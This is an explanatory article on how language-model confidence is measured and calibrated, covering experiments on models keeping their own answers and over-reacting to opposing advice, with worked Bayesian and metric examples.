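# Mechanistic accounts of confidence in language models: stubbornness and sensitivity to criticism

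## What confidence means in a language model and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by producing the continuation piece by piece. In research on these models, confidence means an estimate of the probability that a given answer is correct. People who rely on the answers need this estimate because they cannot check every one. For example, a firm can send only the low-confidence answers to a human reviewer, provided that those answers are more likely to be wrong.

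Language models can seem both stubborn and oversensitive to criticism. A model that can see the answer it has just given tends to keep it, but if contradicted, it may drop the answer and lose more confidence than the contradiction warrants. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured both tendencies in a two-turn experiment, where a model answers, receives advice and answers again. Researchers have traced parts of the internal process by which some models arrive at the confidence they state. The question here is whether anyone has traced the stubbornness and the sensitivity to criticism to a mechanism of that kind.

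### Three measures of confidence

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each new token, it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Log-probability confidence is the probability that this distribution gives to the chosen answer. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so the confidence is the probability of that letter. A longer answer has several tokens, whose probabilities have to be combined. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses their geometric mean. If a model gave its two answer tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its confidence would be the square root of 0.36, or 0.6.

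Verbal confidence is what the model states when asked how sure it is, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as a phrase such as "almost certain". Researchers can measure it without access to token probabilities, which many companies do not release for their models. In a hybrid method called P(True), the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "true".

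The third measure is agreement. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and calculates the share of samples that give the most common answer. In a refinement called semantic entropy, the researcher first groups samples that have the same meaning, even if their wording differs, and then computes how widely the samples are spread across the groups.

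One question in the two-turn experiment was whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model picks 25.3 and that its logit for this option is 3 higher than for the other. Softmax turns that gap into a log-probability confidence of 0.95. When asked to state its confidence as a number, the model writes 80. The researcher then has it answer ten more times, reasoning in writing before each answer, and it picks 25.3 six times, an agreement of 0.6. The written reasoning makes this last figure informative. If the model had replied with only a letter each time, repeated sampling would just have reproduced the letter's probability, and about 95 samples in 100 would have agreed.

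*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition problem about complex numbers that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered correctly with option E. When given the same problem in seven other forms, including a table of options, a dialogue and a Chinese translation, the model chose E twice and A three times, and twice gave no readable answer. Only four of the 21 possible pairs of these seven responses matched, an inconsistency that a user could not have seen from the correct first answer.

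Over many questions, the choice of measure matters quite a lot. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to assess every option of each multiple-choice question. The average error of its confidence was 0.11 when they used P(True) and 0.41 when they asked for a percentage. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared log-probability with verbal confidence in four models that answer without reasoning in writing first. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, log-probability scored 0.62 to 0.80 at separating right from wrong answers, while verbal confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68. In models that do reason first, log-probability lost this advantage, and verbal confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran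 attributes this to the model's uncertainty being spread along the whole chain of reasoning, so that the probability of the final letter captures only a small part of it.

Agreement between answers can also mislead, because a model that has learned something false will repeat it. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) drew three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions. A DeepSeek model made nine errors, and for four of them all three extra answers repeated the error. Nine errors are too few to rank the measures, and larger comparisons do not produce a stable ranking either. In one set of results in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), agreement over ten samples separated right from wrong answers slightly better than verbal confidence for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.81 against 0.79) and clearly worse for Claude Sonnet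 4.6 (0.75 against 0.85). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that disagree about which measure is best, and argues that how researchers set up the comparison can reverse the outcome even when the answers stay the same.

A claim about a model's confidence means little unless the reader knows how confidence was measured. The two-turn experiment used log-probability confidence, whereas the most detailed work on internal processes, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), deals with verbal confidence. Results about one measure may not apply to the other.

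### Calibration and discrimination

Any measure of confidence can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that answers given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. It discriminates well if its correct answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

In a hypothetical set of ten answers, a model gives five a confidence of 0.9 and gets four of these right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6 and gets two right, so its overall accuracy is 60%.

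Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy group by group. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\right|$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin and $N$ is the number of answers. In the example, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the upper bin (0.9 against 0.8) and 0.2 in the lower bin (0.6 against 0.4). Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. Because the formula drops the sign of each gap, researchers often also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when the model is overconfident. Here it is 0.75 minus 0.60, or 0.15.

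The Brier score works answer by answer. With $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, it is the mean squared difference:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The one wrong answer at 0.9 contributes 0.81, more than a third of the total of 2.25. Dividing the total by ten gives a score of 0.225, where lower is better.

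AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The scale from 0.5 to 1 in the comparisons above is AUROC. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 of them and the two tie in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

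Now change the confidences and leave the answers alone.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to five answers, 0.6 to five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 to the same two groups | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 to all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Lowering the two values to 0.8 and 0.4 makes the calibration perfect but leaves the discrimination unchanged. In the bottom row, every answer gets a forecast of 0.6. This equals the overall accuracy, so the ECE is zero, but the forecast does not help in deciding which answers to check. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so it reflects this loss, and the bottom row has the worst score of the three.

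OpenAI's GPT-4o has come close to this constant forecast in practice. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), it stated an average confidence of 99.5% but was right 76.2% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.52. Subtracting 23 points from every rating would nearly eliminate the ECE without making the ratings more informative. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2025), GPT-4o gave a confidence rating of 100 to every one of its answers to 250 questions about formal fallacies.

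Another weakness of ECE is that it changes with the choice of bins. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by the Brier score for that reason, and because a forecaster can minimise its expected Brier score only by reporting the probability it actually assigns. The test uses four-option questions, so a model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models tested did worse than that.

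### Temperature scaling

Log-probability confidence is usually too high in chat models. Part of the cause is instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after instruction tuning. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points on average, and the ECE of the answer probabilities rose by about 13.

The standard repair is temperature scaling. Before applying softmax, the researcher divides all logits $x_i$ by one number, the temperature $\tau$:

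$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/\tau)}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards one another. The researcher chooses the value that minimises ECE on a separate set of questions and then leaves it fixed. For Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, Kumaran and colleagues arrived at 3.3 on the latitude questions, which left an ECE of 0.09, a Brier score of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.88. In the invented Ban Pa Sak example, the same temperature would bring 0.95 down to 0.71. (Text generation has a setting of the same name, which controls how random the output is. In the two-turn experiment that setting stayed at 1.)

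With two options, the confidence in the chosen one depends only on the gap $d$ between the two logits:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-d/\tau)}$$

When there are two options, a larger gap between their logits gives higher confidence at any positive temperature. Temperature scaling therefore preserves the ranking of answers by confidence and leaves AUROC unchanged. It improves calibration without adding any information about which answers are wrong.

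This guarantee does not hold with three or more options, because confidence then depends on more than one rival. For example, the chosen option in one four-option question might lead a single rival by 0.5, with the other two too far behind to matter, while in another question it might lead three equal rivals by 2. At temperature 1 the confidences are 0.62 and 0.71, but at temperature 5 they are 0.52 and 0.33, so the first question now has the higher confidence. In real data the effect tends to be slight. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) applied a temperature of 16.5 to 554 placement decisions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The ECE fell from 0.442 to 0.157, and the AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a change well within chance.

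### How well calibrated current models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested the verbal confidence of eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

That average combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect. To isolate it, the researchers built a test in which only the difficulty varies. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables provide the actual probability. On average, the models stated 34.2%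 for the one-year margin, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

This pattern could arise without any vanity if confidence is a noisy signal that responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. Accuracy would then fall below confidence on hard questions and rise above it on easy ones. Models that reason in writing tracked difficulty more closely, with a correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual probability, against 0.48 for the other models. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern with other material. For each of its twelve models, stated confidence minus accuracy was greater on hard tasks than on standard ones, and the Claude model moved from slight underconfidence (−0.025) to clear overconfidence (0.196). The resemblance to people has limits, though, as Xu, Wen and colleagues found in *Do Language Models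 Mirror Human Confidence?* that the confidence of three older models was less sensitive to difficulty than that of humans.

Whether a model is overconfident therefore depends partly on the questions it is asked. An experiment that used only hard questions would probably find overconfidence even in a model with no tendency to stick to its own answers, which is one reason the studies of stubbornness need a control condition.

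Newer models are not all well calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions and mildly overconfident in the other. By contrast, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four of their question types, although it tied for the best Brier score (0.103).

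### Looking inside a transformer

All these figures describe outputs. To find out where a model's confidence comes from, researchers have to examine the network that produces it, which is a transformer in nearly every current language model.

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. At each token position it carries a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the current position into the logits for the next token.

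Attention moves information from one position to another. At each layer, the model computes weights over other positions and uses them to mix those positions' contents into the current one. A rule called the causal mask sets the weights on all later positions to zero, so the computation at a given token can depend only on that token and the ones before it.

The mask lets researchers determine which text could have influenced the model's computation at a given position. In the prompts used by Kumaran and colleagues, a question and its answer are followed by a line break, called the post-answer position, and then by a request for a confidence rating. The answer can influence the vector at the line break but the request cannot, so any information about confidence there arose independently of the request.

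One tool for examining such vectors is a probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a quantity, such as whether the answer is correct, from the residual stream at a given position and layer. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present there, but the model may not use it.

Steering tests whether a direction in the model's activation space can affect its behaviour. The experimenter takes a direction, such as one that separates high-confidence from low-confidence answers, and adds it to the residual stream while the model runs. A corresponding rise or fall in stated confidence is evidence that the direction can affect it.

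In patching, the experimenter copies a vector from one run of the model into another to test whether that vector is enough to produce an effect. In one version, the experimenter replaces the answer tokens with averages so that the model can't access the answer, then restores the original vector at a single position and layer. If the original confidence returns, even partly, the restored vector was enough to produce that effect. In another version, the experimenter moves a vector from a question the model answered with low confidence to one it answered with high confidence, and checks whether the confidence rating drops.

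Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, not whether it is sufficient. The experimenter removes the component's contribution or replaces it with an average, then checks whether the behaviour persists. Kumaran and colleagues averaged over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases so that the replacement would favour neither.

Attention blocking tests which route information takes through the model. The experimenter stops one chosen position from attending to another and leaves everything else in place. Suppose the stated confidence changes when the position that produces the rating cannot attend to the post-answer position, but stays the same when it cannot attend to the answer itself. Then the information travelled through the post-answer position.

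## Stubbornness: why a model keeps an answer it has given

Keeping an answer is often reasonable. A model that was 95% confident and has received no new information should give the same answer again. A model shows choice-supportive bias only when it is more confident in an answer, and less likely to change it, because the context shows that it gave that answer. Researchers measure this bias by comparing a run in which the model's earlier answer is visible with one in which it is hidden, keeping everything else as similar as possible.

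Psychologists use "choice-supportive bias" for people's tendency to credit an option with more good features once they have chosen it. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025) tested 19 language models for the bias in this older sense, using memory and evaluation tasks adapted from studies of people, and reported that models may favour their initial choices in their judgements. Here the term covers only confidence and changes of answer.

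Several other tendencies can produce the same behaviour. A model might copy the earlier letter without working through the question again. It might favour any answer already in the prompt, no matter who gave it, which psychologists call anchoring. Or it might show confirmation bias, giving more weight to evidence for its answer than to evidence against it.

### The two-turn experiment

The experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) starts with a two-option question about a city's latitude. The wrong option is the true latitude plus or minus 50%, which the researchers chose so that the model would get about three in four questions right. The model answers with a letter, and the researchers record its confidence, measured by log-probability.

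They then run the model again on a longer prompt with the question, the model's reply and a second message. In half of the conditions the reply still contains the letter. In the other half "xx" replaces the letter, and the second message mentions the replacement. Nobody could run this comparison on people, because people remember having answered. A language model has access to an earlier run only if someone puts it in the prompt, so the researchers can hide the first answer from the model while knowing that answer and its confidence in every trial.

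The second message also introduces an adviser, described as another language model trained on the same dataset, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100% in steps of ten. The adviser agrees with the first answer, opposes it, or gives neutral advice, in which case its answer is also "xx". The adviser was fictional, and the researchers wrote its answers to suit each condition. Two ways of displaying the answer, three kinds of advice and six accuracies make 36 conditions. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and a small DeepSeek model answered 500, and OpenAI's o1-preview answered 150.

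When the model gives its final answer, the researchers read the probabilities of the two letters again. They track the model's confidence in the option it chose first, even if it switches to the other. The figures below come from the July 2025 preprint of the study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible, every change followed opposing advice, and none occurred in the 12,000 trials with neutral advice. When the answer was hidden, the model must have changed it in about 12% of neutral-advice trials, because the 32.5% average includes 85.0% after opposing advice and almost none after agreeing advice. Neutral advice gave the model no new information, so these changes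 came from random sampling and small differences in the prompt, and showing the model the single letter it had chosen eliminated them.

Showing the model its answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21. When the answer was hidden and the advice was neutral, average confidence differed by only 0.001 between the two turns, so asking again did not by itself make the model more confident.

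These two results are not fully independent, because both come from the same pair of logits. In the invented Ban Pa Sak example, the chosen option's logit led by 3, which gave a confidence of 0.71 after temperature scaling. Raising that confidence by 0.21, to 0.92, would require a lead of about 8. At the sampling temperature of 1, the same change cuts the chance of sampling the other letter from about 5% to 3 in 10,000. A single change in the logits could therefore explain both the higher confidence and the missing changes of mind.

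Justified confidence played a part, since Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer less often the more confident it was, even when that answer was hidden. But confidence cannot explain the bias, because the same first answers, with the same initial confidence, were used in both the shown and hidden conditions.

Kumaran and colleagues also found no confirmation bias where they could test for one. When the model's answer was hidden from it, agreeing advice moved its confidence about 1.1 times as far as Bayes' rule warrants, and opposing advice exceeded the warranted change by much more. When the answer was visible, confidence after agreeing advice was already mostly above 0.9, which left too little room for a test.

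Other models also changed their minds less often when they could see their first answer. The rate fell by 16.7 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 in GPT-4o and 24.5 in o1-preview. The small DeepSeek model changed its mind more often after advice that agreed with its answer than after advice that opposed it, so Kumaran and colleagues did not study it further. The effect also extended beyond questions about latitude. On trivia questions with four options, their behavioural model predicted Gemma's responses much better once it included whether the first answer was visible. The same behavioural model also fitted answers to maths problems.

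With neutral advice and a hidden answer, however, GPT-4o changed its mind in 35.2% of trials, and its confidence fell by 0.154. With a visible answer, its confidence rose by 0.136, so the fall accounts for a little more than half of the gap between the two displays. Telling the model that someone has replaced its answer with "xx" may cast doubt on that answer, in which case the comparison overstates how much seeing the answer raises confidence. Gemma 3 12B did not lose confidence when its answer was hidden.

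### Copying, facts in the prompt and authorship

To test for copying, Kumaran and colleagues switched to a task that the model can do perfectly, picking the even number out of two two-digit numbers. In one condition they replaced the model's reply with the wrong answer. The model changed this wrong answer in 74.5% of trials and its own correct answer in 8.8%. If it simply repeated whatever letter it saw, the two rates would be the same, so the model still processes the question when an earlier answer is in view.

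This rules out pure copying, but copying could still contribute. Suppose an earlier "b" adds a fixed amount to the logit for "b". The evidence about which number is even would usually outweigh that amount, but on a latitude question, where the lead of one option over the other is smaller, the same amount could decide the answer. The model also kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time on a task where it makes no errors unaided. The advice may explain some of those cases, since one kind always supported the wrong option.

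Kumaran and colleagues also say that copying could not explain the rise in confidence. That would hold for confidence the model states in words, but a tendency to repeat "b" directly raises confidence measured by the log-probability of "b".

The model might also keep its earlier answer because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in its weights. The earlier answer is in the prompt, but the model has to recall a real city's latitude. To test this explanation, the researchers listed 400 invented cities with four-letter names in the prompt, along with their latitudes. Accuracy was 76.0%, about the same as on real cities. The bias remained. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. The main text reports no significant difference in size between this bias and the original, but according to a figure caption in the supplement,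 this one was significantly smaller.

The effect therefore does not require a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory. A preference for whatever information is nearest or easiest to read could still contribute, because the two pieces of information in this prompt differed in both respects. One was a single letter near the end, and the other was a pair of entries in a list of 400. The model evidently found the list hard to use, since it got a quarter of the questions wrong even though the prompt contained all the facts.

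In the last control, the model saw the same letter as before, but the second message described it as "the original answer to the question which was provided by another LLM". The message called this other model LLM 1 and said it was "of similar size (in billions of parameters) to you" and of unknown accuracy. It then introduced the adviser as LLM 2, gave the adviser's stated accuracy and answer, and ended with "You can change the original answer of LLM 1 if you want."

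The bias disappeared when the answer was attributed to a different author. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference within chance. If the model anchored on any earlier answer, the bias would have remained, so this is the best evidence that it matters whether the answer is the model's own. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to stay consistent with itself.

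However, the prompts differed in more than the answer's author. When the answer came from LLM 1, the prompt stated that LLM 1's accuracy was unknown and gave a precise accuracy for the adviser, but when the answer was the model's own, the prompt did not mention its reliability. A model that discounts sources of unknown quality would also ignore LLM 1, whether or not authorship affected it. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding two conditions, one that describes LLM 1 as having the model's own accuracy of about 76%, and one that tells the model the accuracy of its own answer is unknown.

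The order of the text also limits the possible mechanisms. The attribution comes after the answer, in the second message, and the causal mask prevents the vectors at the answer and the line break that follows it from depending on anything in that message. If the text before the second message is the same, those vectors are identical in the versions with and without the bias. The difference therefore arises later, when the model processes the second message and draws on the answer.

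### The same answer in the model's turn or the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. A chat model's prompt contains markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The researchers placed an answer in either a user turn or a model turn, then asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. They used MMLU, a test with four-option questions from 57 subjects, and inserted each of the four options separately. For each question, at least three of the four answers attributed to the model were therefore ones it would not have picked.

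Confidence was higher when the answer stood in the model's turn. The table gives the difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Average of six open-weight models | Range across models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.070 to 0.312 | 0.076 |
| Percentage | 0.181 | 0.015 to 0.354 | 0.112 |
| Phrases from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.025 to 0.461 | 0.222 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report an effect of up to 26% in their abstract. That is roughly the average for the verbal phrases, and individual models vary widely. Llama 3.1 70B's confidence barely differed between the two positions when it had to state a percentage or choose a phrase, while Qwen3 30B's moved by almost half the scale when it chose a phrase. The effect also appeared on maths problems, on questions about common misconceptions and on MMLU questions without listed options.

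This study extends the finding from log-probability confidence to confidence that the model states when asked. It does not fully isolate ownership, because the percentage question asked about "your answer" when the answer was in the model's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's turn, so either the turn or the possessive could be responsible.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also treat the result as evidence against sycophancy, since a deferential model should favour the user's answer. But the user in these prompts only presented a multiple-choice question "with answer" and asked about it, without claiming anything, so the model had little to defer to.

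The researchers found another sign of overconfidence when they added up a model's confidence in all four options of a question. The sum should be 100%, because only one option is correct, but it averaged between 198% and 315% for answers in the model's turn, depending on the measure, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn.

The higher totals are less incoherent than they seem, because each of the four prompts presents a different history, in which the model has supposedly chosen A, B, C or D. The six models answered about 73% of these questions correctly when they chose for themselves. A model that treated every answer in its own turn as its real choice, and gave each one 73% confidence, would reach a total of about 290%. This habit badly harms calibration in a test where three out of four inserted answers are wrong. In ordinary use, the answers in the model's turn are its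 own and are right much more often, so the same habit probably does less harm.

As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose that, when asking for a confidence rating, the developer present the model's answer as if the user had supplied it. On MMLU this lowered ECE by about 0.10 on average for P(True) and 0.26 for the phrases, without retraining.

### Planted judgements and the word "your"

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) separately tested the effect of telling a model that an answer was its own, using questions without correct answers. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and asked for a judgement on a seven-point scale. They then repeated each dilemma with an added line that attributed a position the model had not favoured to a previous answer by the model, the user or another AI. They counted a trial as a commitment if the model now gave this position a higher probability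 than its original favourite.

| Model | Commitment when attributed to the model | To the user | To another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

No model followed an answer attributed to the user clearly more often than one attributed to itself. When the prompt presented a view as GPT-4o's own, the model adopted it in nine out of ten trials, even though it had never held that view. GPT-4o followed answers labeled as its own 74 percentage points more often than answers labeled as another AI's. In GPT-5.4, the gap was 5 points.

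Wang and Koch describe this as a difference between older and newer models. The trend is plausible, but it rests on few models, and they acknowledge that the newer ones in their sample are also more capable. Phi-4 counts as newer in this comparison but is grouped with the older models in another part of the study. Newer models may also still show a weaker form of the effect. GPT-5.2, the newest model that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, was still noticeably more confident in answers from its own turn, although they measured stated confidence, not whether the model adopted a planted view.

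The line that attributed the position to the model began "Note that your previous answer was". To find out which words mattered, Wang and Koch tested every combination of keeping or removing "Note that" and "your", using 20 dilemmas and four models. In the pooled results, removing "your" significantly reduced commitment, but removing "Note that" did not.

The word "your" accounts for the effect on average, but in only one of the four models individually. That model, Qwen-3.7-Max, committed in 35.8% of trials with "your" alone, 32.5% with both elements and 10.0% with neither. GPT-4o needed both elements, committing in 80.6% of trials with the full phrase but only 24.2% with "your" alone and 13.3% with "Note that" alone. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear effect of any wording.

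In a follow-up, Wang and Koch took the trials in which a model had adopted the planted position and added an argument for its original view. Seven of the models kept the planted position in 26% to 47% of these trials, and Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%. Wang and Koch suggest that a model defends the position because it committed to it a round earlier. But the follow-up was an independent call that repeated the planted position in the same words and, as they describe it, contained no record of the model's acceptance. A model that adopted the position after reading those words once may do so again. The selection of trials would produce the same pattern, because it keeps only the dilemmas on which those words had already changed the model's answer.

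The experiments suggest that a model is more likely to keep an answer when the prompt presents it as the model's own, even if that is false. None of them shows that the model recognises its own work. In the wrong-answer condition, in MMLU and in the moral dilemmas, the researchers wrote the answer and the prompt attributed it to the model.

### Whether the bias is irrational

Kumaran and colleagues describe a model's tendency to keep its own answer as irrational. Whether that is fair depends on what the earlier answer could be evidence of.

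For Gemma 3 12B on the latitude questions, the model's first answer should be very little evidence about the city's latitude. The model gives a letter immediately, without written reasoning, and on the second turn it has the same question and the same weights. The letter is a random draw from a distribution that the model can compute again, and the draw tells someone who knows that distribution nothing more about the latitude.

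In practice the model does not recompute the distribution exactly, because a different prompt can shift its confidence in a given answer between turns. The two turns are therefore more like two noisy readings of the same knowledge, and the letter preserves part of the first reading. A sensible observer could give the letter some weight, particularly when the second reading is near 50%.

Gemma's gain in confidence is too large to fit this defence. Whatever the letter is evidence of, average confidence in the first choices should match their accuracy, which was 75.6% on held-out questions of the same kind. The ECE was 0.09, so average confidence after the first turn was within 0.09 of that accuracy, which puts it at 0.67 or higher. It rose by 0.21 with neutral advice, to at least 0.88. The model kept all these answers, so its accuracy could not have improved, and it ended up overconfident by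 at least 12 percentage points.

Keeping the answers is easier to defend. If the adviser offers no information, a second answer drawn from much the same distribution will be no more accurate on average than the first, so a model that never switches loses no accuracy. Stubbornness does harm when someone offers a better answer, or when a user relies on the inflated confidence to decide what to check.

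People show the same bias, but they have a better reason for it. Kumaran and colleagues compare their result with an experiment in which participants judged the direction of moving dots and then estimated the exact angle. The estimates leaned towards the judgement they had already made. By then a person may have only a fading memory of the dots, so the earlier choice can stand in for evidence that is no longer available. Some theories of human confidence give choices this role. A transformer still has the question in its prompt, and in the experiment with fictitious cities the prompt also contained every relevant fact, yet the bias persisted.

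An earlier answer is more useful to a model when it sums up work the model would otherwise have to repeat. Models that reason before answering, such as o1-preview, may choose an answer after a long calculation that later turns do not include. The answer is then the only record of that calculation, and a quick second look would be a poor reason to abandon it. o1-preview changed its answer 42.6% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was shown, the largest reduction of any model in the experiment. Kumaran and colleagues could not measure o1-preview's confidence because OpenAI does not give access to its logits, so it is unknown how much of this persistence was justified.

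## Sensitivity to criticism: how far a model over-reacts to disagreement

How much confidence a model should lose when someone disagrees with it depends on how sure it was and how reliable the other party is. Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine the two and calculate how confident an ideal observer, a perfectly rational reasoner, would be after receiving the advice. A model overweights opposing advice if its confidence falls further than the ideal observer's.

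### The ideal observer

Let $p$ be the model's confidence in its first answer and $r$ the adviser's stated accuracy. On a question with two options, the ideal observer's confidence in the first answer after opposing and after supporting advice is:

$$p_{\text{oppose}} = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{support}} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.80 and the adviser is 70% accurate. The model is right and the adviser wrong with probability 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the reverse is true with probability 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. If they disagree, the model's confidence should fall to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. They are both right with probability 0.56 and both wrong with probability 0.06, so if they agree, its confidence should rise to about 0.90. The model should keep its answer in both cases. An ideal observer switches only when the adviser's accuracy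 is higher than its own confidence.

The overweighting ratio divides the observed change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule warrants. With the first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B had an average ratio of 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for supporting advice. In the example, opposing advice would lower confidence by 0.43 instead of the warranted 0.17, leaving it at about 0.37, so the model would switch to the other option. Supporting advice would raise confidence to 0.91, almost exactly the warranted level.

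The averages do not apply to every trial, so the example shows the scale of the effect but does not predict any single response. When a model is nearly certain, Bayes' rule warrants only a tiny change, so even a modest fall in confidence produces a huge ratio of actual to warranted change. If the adviser is 50% accurate, the warranted change is zero and the ratio is undefined. If the adviser is 100% accurate, the ideal observer's confidence drops to zero, and a model's confidence cannot fall further than that.

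### Advice in the two-turn experiment

After opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its initial answer in 85.0% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 39.2% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues also calculated a signed miscalibration score, the average of observed minus ideal confidence. (The formula in their preprint has the opposite sign, but the scores follow this convention.) The score was −0.30 with the answer hidden, a severe loss of confidence, and +0.086 with it visible.

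When its earlier answer was visible, as in an ordinary conversation, Gemma 3 12B ended up slightly too confident after someone contradicted it, because the boost from seeing that answer more than offset the over-reaction. Kumaran and colleagues estimated the over-reaction by subtracting the average boost of 0.21 from each trial, which gave a ratio of 2.0. In the worked example, this ratio means that confidence falls by 0.34. Adding back the boost leaves confidence at about 0.67, close to the ideal 0.63, although neither the boost nor the over-reaction is rational. The subtraction assumes that the boost is the same size at every level of confidence, which cannot be true near the top of the scale.

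| Model | Changed answer after opposing advice, hidden / visible | Miscalibration after opposing advice, hidden / visible | Overweighting ratio with answer hidden, opposing / supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% / 39.2% | −0.300 / +0.086 | 2.58 / 1.095 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% / 39.2% | −0.338 / +0.007 | 3.40 / 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% / 83.8% | −0.312 / −0.250 | 2.44 / 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% / 36.2% | not measurable | not measurable |

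GPT-4o is the only model in the table that was clearly underconfident after criticism even when it was shown its answer. It also lost confidence after neutral advice, and this loss accounts for about half of its shortfall when the answer was hidden. A similar loss accounts for about a quarter of Gemma 3 27B's shortfall in the same condition. The ratios for these two models may therefore overstate the effect of opposing advice.

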